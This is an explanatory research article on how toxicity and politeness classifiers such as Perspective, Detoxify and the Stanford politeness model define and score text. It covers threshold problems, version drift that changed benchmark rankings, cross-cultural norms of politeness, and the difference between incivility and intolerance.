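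### "That is" or "or otherwise"

Jigsaw got Perspective's training labels by asking crowdworkers to predict whether a comment would make someone leave a discussion, rather than by observing whether anyone left. According to Rieder and Skop, at least ten workers rated each comment on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic", without seeing the rest of the conversation. The instructions described a toxic comment as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, "or otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion" or keep their views to themselves.

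The published definition has "that is" where the instructions have "or otherwise". Hartmann and colleagues point out that this changes the construct. Under the published definition, a comment has to be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to make people leave, while under the instructions either is enough.

An ordinary comment can be toxic under one version but not the other. A crude joke among friends can be rude without making anyone leave. "I am furious about how the nurses treated my mother" isn't rude, but a nurse might stop reading. Neither is toxic under the published definition, but a crowdworker following the instructions could mark both as toxic. The word "otherwise" also suggests that rude comments inherently make people leave, which is the premise that needed testing.

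It is unclear how much difference this made, because a rating on the four-point scale doesn't record the worker's reason. The wording also varied, and the definition Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues quote for Detoxify, which was trained on data Jigsaw released, again uses "that is". But rudeness alone was enough for the label, so a high Perspective score can't be taken as evidence that a comment would drive anyone away.

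### What a score of 0.8 means

According to Jigsaw's documentation, quoted by a user in a question on GitHub, a toxicity score of 0.8 for "You are an idiot" means that 8 out of 10 people would perceive it as toxic. The training labels fit this interpretation. A comment gets the label 0.6 if 6 out of 10 raters tagged it as toxic, according to ModsysML's *Google*, a software vendor's copy of the documentation.

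On this reading, the score predicts how many readers would object, not how strongly. That number depends on who the readers are, so a single score can't be right for every audience. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people for *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* and found that LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had been harassed were more likely than others to call a comment from Reddit, Twitter or 4chan toxic.

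Another problem is that Jigsaw, according to Hartmann and colleagues, normalised the scores against a dataset that was half toxic and half non-toxic, a mix found in hardly any real forum. A score of 0.8 could therefore mean that eight in ten readers would find a comment toxic, at best, only for text with the same even mix.

A simplified calculation shows how much the mix matters. Suppose every comment is either toxic or not, and that 80% of the comments scoring 0.8 in the balanced dataset are toxic. Suppose also that toxic comments get the same spread of scores everywhere, and so do harmless ones. In a corpus where a share π of the comments is toxic, the share of toxic comments among those with score s is then:

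s × π / (s × π + (1 − s) × (1 − π))

| Toxic comments in the corpus | Toxic share of comments scoring 0.8 | Score at which 80% are toxic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 80% | 0.80 |
| 30% | 63% | 0.90 |
| 10% | 31% | 0.97 |
| 1% | 4% | 0.997 |

On a forum where 1% of comments are toxic, a comment scoring 0.8 would have only about a 4% chance of being toxic. If a platform acted on every comment scoring above 0.8, more than 4% of those comments would be toxic, because higher-scoring comments are more likely to be toxic. But the same threshold would still produce very different precision on different forums.

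### Why thresholds don't travel

The distribution of toxicity scores can differ between languages. Nogara and colleagues ran Perspective on German tweets about Covid-19 vaccines and on their English translations, and the median score was 0.132 in German and 0.012 in English. Topic and length can also affect the distribution. Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, according to research that Hartmann and colleagues cite, and Jigsaw's documentation didn't mention this limit.

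Jigsaw suggested in its documentation that social scientists studying harassment try thresholds of 0.7 or 0.9, and that engineers filtering training data use 0.9 or 0.95, because lower thresholds increase the potential for bias. Nogara and colleagues note that researchers commonly used values between 0.5 and 0.7. Hartmann and colleagues add that the available guidance had been validated only for particular datasets and tasks. A better threshold also can't fix a mismatch between toxicity and the concept a researcher wants to measure. When the scores were used to detect political incivility in tweets by members of the US Congress, no threshold gave an F1 above 0.33.

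Jigsaw advised against fully automated moderation because any toxicity model makes mistakes. But Coral Project's *talk-plugin-toxic-comments* documents a plugin that rejects comments scoring above 0.8 by default. The plugin was written for a commenting system that news publishers use. A news site that kept this default would have adopted a threshold without checking it against its own readers' comments.

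### The same texts, scored again

A threshold that works for one corpus can also stop working when the model changes. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis et al., 2023) rescored texts that other researchers had scored with Perspective.

Pozzobon and colleagues' main case was RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentences from web pages. Researchers give a language model the first half of each sentence as a prompt, to test how readily it continues with toxic text. In scores from before September 2020, 21,744 prompts were above 0.5 and so counted as toxic. In scores from February 2023, only 11,676 were. About 10,000 prompts had moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 the other way. They put the net reduction at 49%, although their counts give 46%.

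Many of the largest changes were corrections. The older model had given 0.87 to the opening of a sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, and the newer one gave it 0.01. The score for "Are you developing an IoT product" fell from 0.78 to 0.02. The newer model also gave high scores to several prompts with obvious swearing that the older one had missed. Jigsaw had good reason to retrain the model, but scores from the two versions are not comparable.

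This affected rankings of language models. HELM, a benchmark that compares language models on many tasks, had published toxicity results for 37 of them. Its maintainers scored each model's output only once, when they added the model. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the outputs in April 2023, the share of toxic outputs changed for 13 models, and there were 24 changes of rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd because its share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. One Microsoft model dropped two places although its share stayed at 9.6%. The least toxic models hardly moved, so the benchmark was still useful for telling good models from bad ones, but not for ordering models with similar results.

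Research on making language models less toxic was particularly vulnerable to changes in Perspective. Researchers often scored their new method with the current version and copied the results for older methods from earlier papers. Since newer versions tended to give lower scores, a new method could look better just because it was scored later. When the same text from one method, UDDIA, was rescored only months after publication, a standard measure of its toxicity fell from 33.2% to 23.6%. Pozzobon and colleagues found no announcement from Jigsaw, Perspective's developer, that would explain the drop.

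Users could not request an older version of the Perspective model, and Jigsaw warned that it could not announce every update. Pozzobon and colleagues recommended rescoring everything with the current version, but this will no longer be possible when the service closes. Hartmann and colleagues have therefore archived Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets.

### Labelling, filtering and grading with one tool

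Errors in a measuring instrument usually come to light when someone compares it with another instrument. In work on language models, Perspective often filled several roles, which made this less likely. Hartmann and colleagues describe a loop that runs roughly as follows:

1. Researchers score a large collection of text with Perspective and treat the scores as labels. One dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, contains the 100,000 most toxic and 100,000 least toxic of 7 million documents, as its creator, tomekkorbak, explains. The sorting relied on Perspective's scores.
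2. Developers remove text with high scores before training a language model on the rest. Google and DeepMind have reported doing this. Other developers use the labelled text to steer a finished model away from toxic output.
3. Evaluators give the model prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, usually collect 25 continuations of each, and score them with Perspective. One common measure is the average of the worst score for each prompt.
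4. Developers compare models and methods on these results, and prefer the ones with lower scores.

Suppose Perspective wrongly gives high scores to a harmless expression in African American English, a dialect it is known to over-flag. In step 2 the expression disappears from the training text, so the model is unlikely to learn to use it. In step 3 the model gets a low toxicity score partly because it avoids the expression, so Perspective's mistake looks like an improvement in safety.

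The opposite error, a low score for offensive text, can also go undetected. If Perspective gave a low score to "With respect, people of your faith do not belong here", the sentence would stay in the training text. A model that learned to write such sentences would then pass the evaluation, because Perspective would also be used to score its output.

People could discover both mistakes by reading the outputs or by using an independently developed classifier. A second classifier trained on Perspective's labels would help less because it would have learned many of the same errors.

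The mechanism is convincing, but the size of its effect is unknown. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for the loop is qualitative. Their review also assigns each paper to a single type of use, so it can't show how many projects used Perspective both to filter the training text and to grade the result.

### The case for Perspective

Researchers had practical reasons to use Perspective. It was free, covered 18 languages, and returned a score in about a tenth of a second, and Jigsaw raised the usage limit on request. For a social scientist with millions of comments and no budget for annotators, the realistic alternative was often a word list.

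Perspective was also unusually well documented for a commercial product. Jigsaw published papers, datasets, descriptions of its models and much of its labelling scheme. Its researchers published their finding that the model scored "I am a gay man" as toxic, and Jigsaw later ran a public competition to reduce this kind of bias. The documentation had serious gaps, above all about who the annotators were. Still, Rieder and Skop could criticise the labelling instructions only because Jigsaw had made them public. Hartmann and colleagues warn that the amount of criticism doesn't show that Perspective was worse than its closed competitors, whose failures are harder for outsiders to examine.

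Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective was very poor at detecting hate speech in tweets representative of a single day on Twitter, but still outperformed academic models. According to Nogara and colleagues, even a classifier that researchers had built specifically for German Telegram messages reached an F1 of only 54.75%, compared with 53.50% for Perspective.

Many objections to the score also depend on how it is used. A newspaper that sorts its comments by score, so that moderators see the worst ones first, only needs worse comments to score higher. A score of 0.8 doesn't have to mean anything in particular, because a person still makes the decision. A researcher who reports that 12% of a country's political tweets are toxic, however, relies on the threshold, the classifier's version and the construct.

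### What replaces it

In Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the company explains the closure by pointing to advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool. It offers no help with moving to another service. The main candidates differ in who defines the category and in whether a researcher can return to the same version later:

| Tool | Source of the definition | Can a researcher keep the same version? |
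| --- | --- | --- |
| Perspective | Jigsaw | No |
| Detoxify | Jigsaw, through the training data | Yes, by keeping a copy of the model |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | OpenAI, in thirteen fixed categories | No |
| Open guard models, such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma | Whoever writes the prompt | Yes, by keeping both the model and the prompt |

Detoxify is the closest substitute because its developers trained it on the datasets from Jigsaw's three public competitions. It therefore measures Jigsaw's construct, with the same uncertainty about what the labels mean. It covers only seven languages, and its developers warn that it tends to score swearing as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author", so it might well flag "That was bloody brilliant".

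OpenAI's endpoint, a free web service for checking text, comes closest to repeating Perspective's history. Hartmann and colleagues note that users call a model named "omni-moderation-latest", and that OpenAI can change the model behind that name. A study that relied on it could have the same problem as the HELM rankings.

Guard models are language models that check text against a written policy. The policy makes the definition of toxicity explicit, and a researcher can replace Jigsaw's "or otherwise" with "and" by editing a sentence. But two studies that used the same guard model may have measured different things if their policies differed. Hartmann and colleagues observe that researchers record prompt versions no more carefully than providers recorded model versions. For new projects, they recommend using open models with fixed versions, checking them against human labels where possible,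 and disclosing any prompt in full.

None of these tools can extend a series of Perspective scores, because a 0.7 from Detoxify isn't equivalent to a 0.7 from Perspective. Researchers who want to continue an old study can score the original texts with a new tool and see where the new scores differ from the old ones. They will have to obtain the texts themselves, because the archive contains only scores and record identifiers. Some of the original posts may no longer be available.

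## Politeness and impoliteness

Jigsaw's definition of toxicity starts with the word "rude" but doesn't explain what makes a comment rude. Linguists have mostly approached rudeness by studying its opposite, politeness, which is wording that shows regard for the addressee's wish to be respected and not imposed on. Most research on politeness classifiers starts from a theory that Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson published in 1978 and expanded in 1987.

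### Face, and what threatens it

Politeness theory is about "face", the public self-image that people want others to respect. *Intention and Face in Dialog* (2024) describes its two sides as positive face, the desire to have one's wants appreciated, and negative face, the desire to act freely. Ordinary conversation constantly threatens both. Criticism threatens the hearer's positive face, and a request threatens their negative face because it presses them to do something they hadn't planned.

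Brown and Levinson sorted the ways of making such a threat into four strategies. Someone who wants a colleague to check a report could use any of them:

| Strategy | How it works | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bald on-record | States the request directly | "Check this report." |
| Positive politeness | Shows liking or common ground | "You're so good at spotting mistakes. Shall we go through this report?" |
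| Negative politeness | Plays down the imposition | "Sorry to bother you, but could you possibly check this report?" |
| Off-record | Hints | "I've read this report so often that I can't see the mistakes any more." |

The choice depends on how much power the hearer has over the speaker, how distant the two are socially, and how much the speaker is asking for. Brown and Levinson add these up:

weight of the threat = social distance + hearer's power over the speaker + size of the imposition

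The theory predicts more politeness as the weight increases. The terms have no agreed units, so the formula is useful for comparing situations but not for measuring them. A manager can say "Check this report" to an assistant about a single page, but the same words would be startling from a new assistant asking the director to check 200 pages. A classifier that reads only the sentence can't tell these situations apart.

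Hints are especially hard for software. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, had a language model sort feedback on things like recitals into the four strategies. It correctly classified all 31 of the bald remarks but only one of the 14 off-record ones. The people who labelled the feedback knew what the speaker really thought, so they could recognise a remark like "It was interesting" as veiled criticism, while the model was given only the words.

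### Is impoliteness in the words?

A speaker can leave out politeness without being rude. In *Impoliteness: Using Language to Cause Offence*, the linguist Culpeper (2011) treats rudeness as something people do with language, not just a lack of politeness. Two prompts from PLUM, a collection introduced in *No Universal Courtesy* (Mehta, Saxena and colleagues, 2026), illustrate the difference. "Explain quantum entanglement" is a plain command, while "You probably do not even understand quantum entanglement, but explain it anyway" also attacks the addressee.

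Linguists disagree about whether an expression can be impolite in itself. Many hold that it can't, because context can always reverse its effect. Friends insult each other affectionately, which is why the annotators in Caselli's study couldn't classify "I miss you bitch!!". But Culpeper argued in *Conventionalized impoliteness formulae* (2010) that some expressions are, in a sense, inherently impolite. Van Olmen, Andersson and Culpeper made the same case in *Inherent linguistic impoliteness* (2023) for insults of the form "you idiot" in Dutch, English and Polish.

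In *A corpus-based exploration of British English impoliteness formulae*, Culpeper, van Dorst and Gillings (2025) searched recorded British speech for formulae that Culpeper had described earlier, and raters judged whether each one occurred in an impolite context. Five variants had a clearly defined form and a strong association with impolite contexts. They included insulting forms of address, dismissals and "silencers", which tell someone to shut up. Taboo words didn't seem to strengthen the association, although the researchers describe their evidence on this as weak.

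This suggests that both sides are partly right. Some wordings occur in hostile contexts often enough for a classifier to learn the connection, but it will still misclassify banter. If the result on taboo words holds up, it is a further reason not to rely on lists of swear words, which already miss insults like "you idiot".

### How the Stanford corpus defines politeness

Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Sudhof and colleagues (2013) introduced the best-known politeness classifier and the Stanford Politeness Corpus in *A computational approach to politeness with application to social factors*. The corpus contains 10,957 requests, of which 4,353 are messages between Wikipedia editors and 6,604 are comments on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. The team chose requests because they impose on the addressee and so give writers a reason to be polite. Each request has exactly two sentences,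 and the second ends in a question mark.

Five annotators living in the United States rated each request. They imagined that a co-worker had emailed it to them, and moved a slider between "very impolite" and "very polite". Some people use the ends of a slider freely while others stay near the middle, so the team normalised each rating by subtracting that annotator's average and dividing by the annotator's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the ratings spread. The politeness score of a request is the average of its five normalised ratings.

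This makes politeness relative, so a score of zero means that a request is about as polite as the average one on its site, not that it is neutral. If every Wikipedia editor became more courteous, a new corpus built the same way would still average zero, and a quarter of its requests would still fall in the group the team calls "impolite". The paper gives "What is your native language?" as an example of a less polite type of request, though few people would call it rude.

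The team then sorted the requests by score into four equal groups and counted how often all five annotators had moved the slider in the same direction:

| Quartile | Wikipedia | Stack Exchange |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Least polite | 62% | 37% |
| Second | 8% | 4% |
| Third | 3% | 6% |
| Most polite | 51% | 46% |

With randomly shuffled ratings, the figure stayed below 20% in every quartile, so annotators shared some idea of what is very polite or very impolite. But part of the contrast between the outer and middle quartiles comes from averaging. When some annotators rate a request as polite and others rate it as rude, their ratings cancel out and the request lands in the middle half, where its average looks the same as that of a request everyone found bland.

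### What 83.8% accuracy means

Because the middle scores were unreliable, the team trained and tested the classifier only on the top and bottom quartiles, which they called "polite" and "impolite". It classified 83.8% of the Wikipedia requests correctly. New groups of three annotators matched the original label on 86.7% of the same requests, so the classifier came close to human performance, but only on the half of the corpus that people find easier to judge.

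A classifier run on ordinary text must also handle the middle half of requests. If it did no better than chance on these, its accuracy on all Wikipedia requests would be 0.5 × 83.8% + 0.5 × 50%, or about 67%. The true figure may be higher, but many of the middle requests have no clear right answer.

Researchers have tried to work around the missing middle. *Analysing Developers Affectiveness through Markov chain Models* (2018), a study of software developers' comments, used the Stanford classifier and treated any comment with a confidence below 0.5 as neutral. However, low confidence isn't a good sign of neutrality, because a classifier can also be unsure about text unlike its training data. *Conversations Gone Alright* (2021) instead describes a model that predicts a score on a continuous scale. Its developers trained it on the Stanford requests and a collection of rated statements, and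 its predictions correlated with human ratings at 0.66. The predictions therefore accounted for about 44% of the variation in the ratings, which is a more sober description of the state of the art at the time than "near-human".

The classifier was also less accurate on a different site. Trained on Wikipedia and tested on Stack Exchange, it was right 67.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of this drop happened because Stack Exchange requests are harder to judge. Even a classifier trained on them reached only 78.2%, and people reached 80.9%. The gap of about 11 points between the two classifiers came from training on a different site.

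In *Speech Act Patterns for Improving Generalizability of Explainable Politeness Detection Models*, Aljanaideh (2025) found that models whose decisions people can inspect still fall short on unfamiliar sites because they rely on words specific to the site they learned from. Aljanaideh instead had GPT-4 label what each part of a text does, then trained a model on those labels. This worked better than other explainable methods on new sites but worse on the original one.

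### What "please" does

Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil's team improved their classifier's accuracy by 3 to 4 percentage points by adding 20 politeness markers from linguistic theory to the individual words it already used. The markers take grammar into account, which matters for words like "please". Requests with "please" inside a sentence, as in "Could you please say more", had an average politeness score of +0.49, and 57% of them were in the most polite quartile. Requests with "please" at the start of a sentence averaged −0.30, and only 22% were in that quartile.

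The researchers suggest that "please" inside a sentence usually accompanies other softeners, such as "could you". At the start of a sentence, it tends to introduce a command, which can make the courtesy seem insincere. The evidence for the second pattern is weaker, because its score passes only the loosest of the paper's significance tests and 22% isn't reliably different from the 25% expected by chance.

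Both numbers are averages over requests that contain the pattern, so they don't measure what the word itself adds. Deleting "please" from "Please do not remove warnings" would hardly make it more polite. The low score probably comes from the command, and perhaps from the situation, since editors who write such commands are often objecting to something the other person did. The position of "please" doesn't determine whether a request is polite either. *Contextualized Embeddings for Enriching Linguistic Analyses on Politeness* (Aljanaideh, Fosler-Lussier and de Marneffe, 2020) used a model to group uses of a word by context and also found "please" in the middle of impolite requests, such as "Would you please stop?"

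The fourth test sentence, "Please do not remove warnings", matches the Stanford paper's example of an opening "please". A classifier that had learned this pattern would lean towards "impolite", but the pattern's average score of −0.30 is less than half a standard deviation below the mean, so "slightly less polite than usual" would describe it better. Every request in the corpus also ends with a question, which would have influenced the annotators' ratings, and the test sentence has no question.

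Under Brown and Levinson's theory, the message's politeness depends on who wrote it. The directness is normal from an administrator enforcing a site rule, because the administrator has authority and is asking for little, but it could sound bossy from a newcomer addressing an administrator. The message isn't offensive in either case under any of the definitions compared earlier, so a platform that removed "impolite" messages might delete a volunteer's attempt to protect an article.

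### Markers in other languages

How polite a marker seems can also depend on the language. *Studying Politeness across Cultures using English Twitter and Mandarin Weibo* (Li, Hickman and colleagues, 2020) compared 5,300 US tweets with 5,300 posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network. Expressions of thanks were almost three times as strongly correlated with politeness on Weibo as on Twitter, and words that claim membership of a group were also more strongly correlated with it. Of the two Mandarin words for "you", the honorific *nín* was associated with politeness and the plain *nǐ* with impoliteness. Mentioning the addressee at all tended to seem impolite on Weibo but not on Twitter. The researchers point out that Mandarin speakers often omit pronouns, so an explicit "you" can sound like an interrogation.

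They also give the example of a generous Mandarin invitation that translates as "Come and eat with us, or I will get mad at you!", which an American might take as a threat. A classifier trained on American readers' judgments of politeness could make the same mistake.

The same religious expression in Arabic can be polite or impolite. *ADAB* (Al-Khalifa, Ghezaiel and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem and introduces a dataset of 10,000 tweets, video comments and reviews. A prayer can wish someone good or harm, and a pious exclamation can express admiration or exasperation. The best model in the study labelled one text neutral, though it begins with "Glory be to God" and goes on to disparage a person.

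ADAB has a neutral class, which the Stanford classifier lacks, and 71% of its texts are in it. Another 19% are polite and 10% impolite. The team had removed profanity and explicit insults, so these shares aren't natural rates, but they show how much text a two-way classifier may be forcing into the wrong category. The large neutral share also makes accuracy misleading. With no examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from 2025, reached 74.9% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 0.29, exactly the scores it would get by labeling every test text neutral. With three examples, its macro-F1 rose to 0.71, still below the 0.86 of a smaller model trained on the dataset.

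For Hindi and Spanish, the best evidence about how people perceive politeness comes from Srinivasan and Choi (2022), whose *TyDiP* dataset contains 500 Wikipedia requests in each of nine languages. Most English markers had roughly the same association with politeness across the nine languages. "Please" was associated with politeness in all of them except Spanish. Srinivasan and Choi matched markers across languages with translation software, and they caution that exceptions like this one could be matching errors.

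PLUM has 500 prompts each in English, Hindi and Spanish, but Mehta and colleagues used them to test how politeness affects the quality of chatbots' answers. In Spanish, all five chatbots scored highest on the category of blunt, challenging rudeness, and Mehta's team attributes this to a cultural acceptance of directness. The experiment can't support that conclusion, because no Spanish speakers rated how polite the prompts seemed. Software scored the answers, partly with a readability formula designed for English. PLUM's categories are also debatable, since it classes "Could you please help me understand" as positive politeness, while the Stanford team counts "could you" and "please" as negative politeness.

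The agreement figures for these datasets vary widely:

| Data | Who judged the texts | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TyDiP, Hindi | Three crowdworkers per request | Correlation of 0.39 |
| TyDiP, Spanish | Three crowdworkers per request | Correlation of 0.52 |
| US Twitter | Two briefed native speakers per post | Alpha of 0.53 |
| Mandarin Weibo | Two briefed native speakers per post | Alpha of 0.66 |
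| ADAB, Arabic | Two linguists on the project team | Kappa of 0.70 |
| PLUM, three languages | Annotators who also revised the prompts | Kappa of 0.83 |

The agreement figures use different statistics, so they don't show that Arabic speakers agree about politeness more than Hindi speakers do. They probably have more to do with how each team worked. ADAB's linguists met by video every day for nine months to discuss their disagreements. For PLUM, a language model drafted prompts to fit each category and people then edited them, so the prompts, like those in HateCheck, are clear cases by design. TyDiP's crowdworkers rated real messages without such help, and their lower agreement is probably closer to what a platform would find among its own users.

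### Polite by whose standards?

A politeness score can miss what a culture considers polite, as research on Persian *taarof* shows. *Taarof* is a system of ritual courtesy in which, for instance, a taxi driver may decline payment and the passenger is expected to insist. *We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) tested a language model on such situations and scored its replies with Polite Guard, an open-source politeness classifier. Polite Guard rated 84.5% of the replies as polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7% met Persian expectations. A reply that warmly thanks the driver and accepts the free ride, for example, would be rated polite even though it breaks the custom.

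Norms vary within a country too. *Gender and Politeness Perception* (Aljanaideh, 2026) found that women rated emails with formal phrases as more polite than men did, while men gave higher ratings to emails with informal language. The Stanford score averages over such differences.

The reverse error, in which a classifier marks someone as rude for following a different norm, could do more harm. Several of the Stanford markers make this error plausible. Direct questions averaged −0.27, and requests with a blunt opening, such as "So can you retrieve it or not?", averaged −0.43. Someone writing in a second language may know "can you" but not "would you by any chance", and someone from a culture that values directness may see no need for the longer form. Formality could add to the problem. Srinivasan and Choi tested their classifier on pairs of informal English sentences and formal rewrites, and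 it gave the formal version a higher probability of being polite in 68% of pairs.

None of these datasets records whether a writer was using a first or second language, so they can't show whether classifiers penalise second-language writers more than human readers do. In TyDiP, bilingual annotators agreed less when they rated English requests (an average correlation of 0.36) than when they rated requests in their own language (0.46). The two sets of requests were different, which could explain some of the gap, but politeness does seem harder to judge in a second language. To test the effect on writers, researchers would need requests for the same favour from first- and second-language speakers, rated by readers from both groups as well as by the classifier.

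Politeness scores are more reliable for comparing large groups who write in the same language and setting, because errors on individual messages matter less if they affect both groups equally. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues used their scores to test politeness theory's prediction that power makes people less polite. Wikipedia editors who later won election as administrators had been more polite than those who lost. After the election, the winners became less polite and the losers became more polite. On Stack Exchange, people asking questions were more polite than those replying to them. The team found the same patterns when they repeated the analyses with human ratings.

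Researchers have also used politeness to try to predict which discussions will turn hostile, as in *Conversations Gone Awry* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2018). A moderator could use politeness scores to decide which threads to watch. It would be much harder to justify deleting a message or rating an employee based on one score, especially if the writer learned politeness outside the United States. A low score isn't evidence of hostility, and a high score doesn't rule it out. For example, "With respect, people of your faith do not belong here" is hostile but opens with a mark of deference.

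## Incivility and intolerance

Researchers who study political discussion distinguish incivility from intolerance. Incivility is a needlessly disrespectful tone towards people or topics, while intolerance means denying people equal standing or rights, whatever the tone. A moderator who judged only manners would miss the intolerance in "With respect, people of your faith do not belong here" and might object to "That was bloody brilliant". The communication scholar Patrícia Rossini argued that the two should be separated because rude exchanges can be part of healthy democratic debate, whereas intolerance undermines it.

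One argument against using tone to find harmful speech is that incivility concerns tone, intolerance concerns content, and each occurs without the other, so a measure of tone can't stand in for a measure of harm. The two premises hold up fairly well, but the conclusion needs more support, because incivility and intolerance can still occur together often enough for one to predict the other.

### Tone and standing

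*Patterns of Incivility on U.S. Congress Members' Social Media Accounts* (2022) adopts a common definition of incivility, which covers anything that conveys "an unnecessarily disrespectful tone" towards a forum, its participants or its topics. In *Beyond Hate*, Herrmann, Eder and colleagues (2026) define intolerance as content that threatens democracy and pluralism, such as prejudice, calls for segregation, or stereotypes that disqualify a group.

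The sentence about faith opens courteously but denies members of a religion a place in the community. Adding a swear word would make it uncivil without making it more intolerant. "That was bloody brilliant" is not intolerant. It is uncivil under Herrmann's codebook, which includes profanity whether or not it has a target. Under the common definition it might not be, since praise with a swear word shows no disrespect. "Read the bill, you idiot" is uncivil under both definitions, but it does not deny the addressee any rights.

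The codebook does not fully separate tone from content. One of its types of incivility is derogatory language about individuals or groups, including images that dehumanise a demographic group. The same feature of a meme can therefore qualify it as both uncivil and intolerant, so some of the overlap between the two categories results from their definitions.

### How often they come apart

Bianchi, Hills and colleagues (2022), in *It's Not Just Hate*, looked for both in 40,136 tweets about immigration from the US and the UK. Ten trained students could give each tweet any of six labels:

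| Label | Dimension | Tweets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outrage | Incivility | 6,743 |
| Insults | Incivility | 5,040 |
| Profanity | Incivility | 4,074 |
| Character assassination | Incivility | 3,436 |
| Discrimination | Intolerance | 10,437 |
| Hostility | Intolerance | 2,699 |

"Hostility" combines several rarer labels, including dehumanisation and serious threats. The students met to settle every disagreement instead of voting, and sometimes agreed on a label that none of them had chosen alone.

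Of the tweets, 22,007 had no label and 18,129 had at least one. The two intolerance labels appear 13,136 times in total, so at least 4,993 of the labelled tweets, more than a quarter, were uncivil without being intolerant. One can't tell from the counts how many were intolerant in a civil tone. The dataset probably under-represents such tweets, because the team used Perspective to find potentially toxic tweets for about 60% of the sample, and a search for toxic-sounding tweets is likely to miss polite ones.

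Herrmann and colleagues relabelled 2,030 memes from Hateful Memes, a widely used benchmark of images with captions, for incivility and intolerance. Half of the memes were neither uncivil nor intolerant, 31% were both, 13% were uncivil but tolerant, and 6% were civil but intolerant. The labels mostly reflect the judgement of two experts, who could outvote the third annotator whenever they agreed. The experts' agreement with each other (kappa) was 0.77 for incivility and 0.78 for intolerance, but their agreement with the third annotator, a trained non-expert, was only 0.37 to 0.42. The distinction may therefore be hard to apply without a background in the theory.

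Based on these proportions, tone seems to be a fairly good proxy for intolerance. A perfect detector of incivility would flag 44% of the memes. It would find 84% of the intolerant ones, and 70% of the memes it flagged would be intolerant, a result few real classifiers improve on.

The result is unlikely to carry over to a platform, though. The people who built the benchmark selected its memes, and more than a third are intolerant. Ordinary conversation contains plenty of swearing but much less intolerance, so a far larger share of the flags would be wrong. The detector would also miss every intolerant message written in a civil tone, so a writer who learned that a platform removes rude posts could drop the insults and keep the intolerant message.

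### What "hateful" meant in the memes

The memes already had a label from the original benchmark, either "hateful" or not. By comparing it with the new labels, Herrmann and colleagues could work out what the old one had captured:

| New label | Memes | Originally labelled "hateful" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Racism | 208 | 92% |
| Gender intolerance | 153 | 92% |
| Religious intolerance | 186 | 91% |
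| Political intolerance | 63 | 35% |
| Vulgar | 537 | 60% |
| Civil | 1,140 | 10% |

The old label follows content more closely than tone. It matches the new intolerance label on 89% of the memes and the new incivility label on 80%. The 10% rate among civil memes fits this pattern, since about 11% of them were intolerant, although the two percentages may refer to different memes.

Political intolerance means treating opposing views as illegitimate or calling for the elimination of political actors. Of all the relabelled memes, 35% were labelled "hateful", and politically intolerant memes were no more likely than others to have that label. Herrmann and colleagues argue that the Hateful Memes benchmark leaves its priorities implicit, but its definition of hate lists protected characteristics, such as race, religion and disability, and political views aren't among them. Anyone who reports a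 model's score on Hateful Memes as a score for harmful content in general overlooks this choice of scope.

Training on the new labels changed the kind of errors a model made more than the number. After training on the old labels, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that reads images and text, missed 58% of hateful memes and wrongly flagged 4% of the others. After training on the new ones, it missed 36% of intolerant memes and wrongly flagged 9% of the others. Accuracy was almost the same, at 77% and 76%. Training it on both sets of labels together raised accuracy to 82% for hatefulness and 81% for intolerance.

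Bianchi and colleagues ran two existing models on their tweets and found that both detected discrimination but largely missed incivility, as one would expect of hate speech detectors. They also conclude that the models failed to detect hostility, but the evidence for this is weaker because they compared each model's single yes-or-no output with one label at a time. Even a model that flagged every intolerant tweet and nothing else would have an F1 of at most 0.41 for hostility, since most of its flags would be for discrimination.

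### Toxicity scores as a measure of incivility

Political scientists often use an existing toxicity score instead of collecting new labels. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) describes this practice as common and follows it, using Detoxify. Frimer, Aujla and colleagues (2022), in *Incivility Is Rising Among American Politicians on Twitter*, ran a classifier on all 1.3 million tweets that members of Congress had posted since 2009 and reported a 23% increase in incivility over a decade. Such findings are reliable only if the classifier at least measures tone correctly.

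Hede, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) tested this assumption for Perspective in *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News*. They collected 51 transcripts of three television programmes from February 2019. Pairs of raters read 219 excerpts of about 200 words each and judged how rude, hostile, quarrelsome and agitated each one was. On the combined scale, where 10 is the least civil, *Hannity* on Fox News averaged 7.1, *The Rachel Maddow Show* on MSNBC 5.0 and *PBS NewsHour* 3.9. Perspective also gave Fox the highest average toxicity, 0.33, but put PBS (0.17) slightly above MSNBC (0.15). Across the excerpts, its scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.51.

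Much of MSNBC's incivility was sarcasm. In one excerpt, the host mocks the president for proposing fireworks on the Fourth of July as though it were a new idea. Raters gave the excerpt 7.6, but Perspective gave it 0.10. On PBS, guests used words that raise a toxicity score even when the conversation is civil. They included a woman describing sexual abuse and a teacher who called arming teachers "the stupidest thing" she had ever heard. Neutral words such as "Muslim", "gay" and "killed" alone raised the scores of short test sentences to 0.5 or higher.

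The team deliberately included many notably civil and uncivil passages, so the averages don't describe the programmes as a whole. The comparison is still fair, because Perspective and the raters judged the same excerpts. It is evidence against Perspective as a measure of tone, regardless of how well it detects intolerance.

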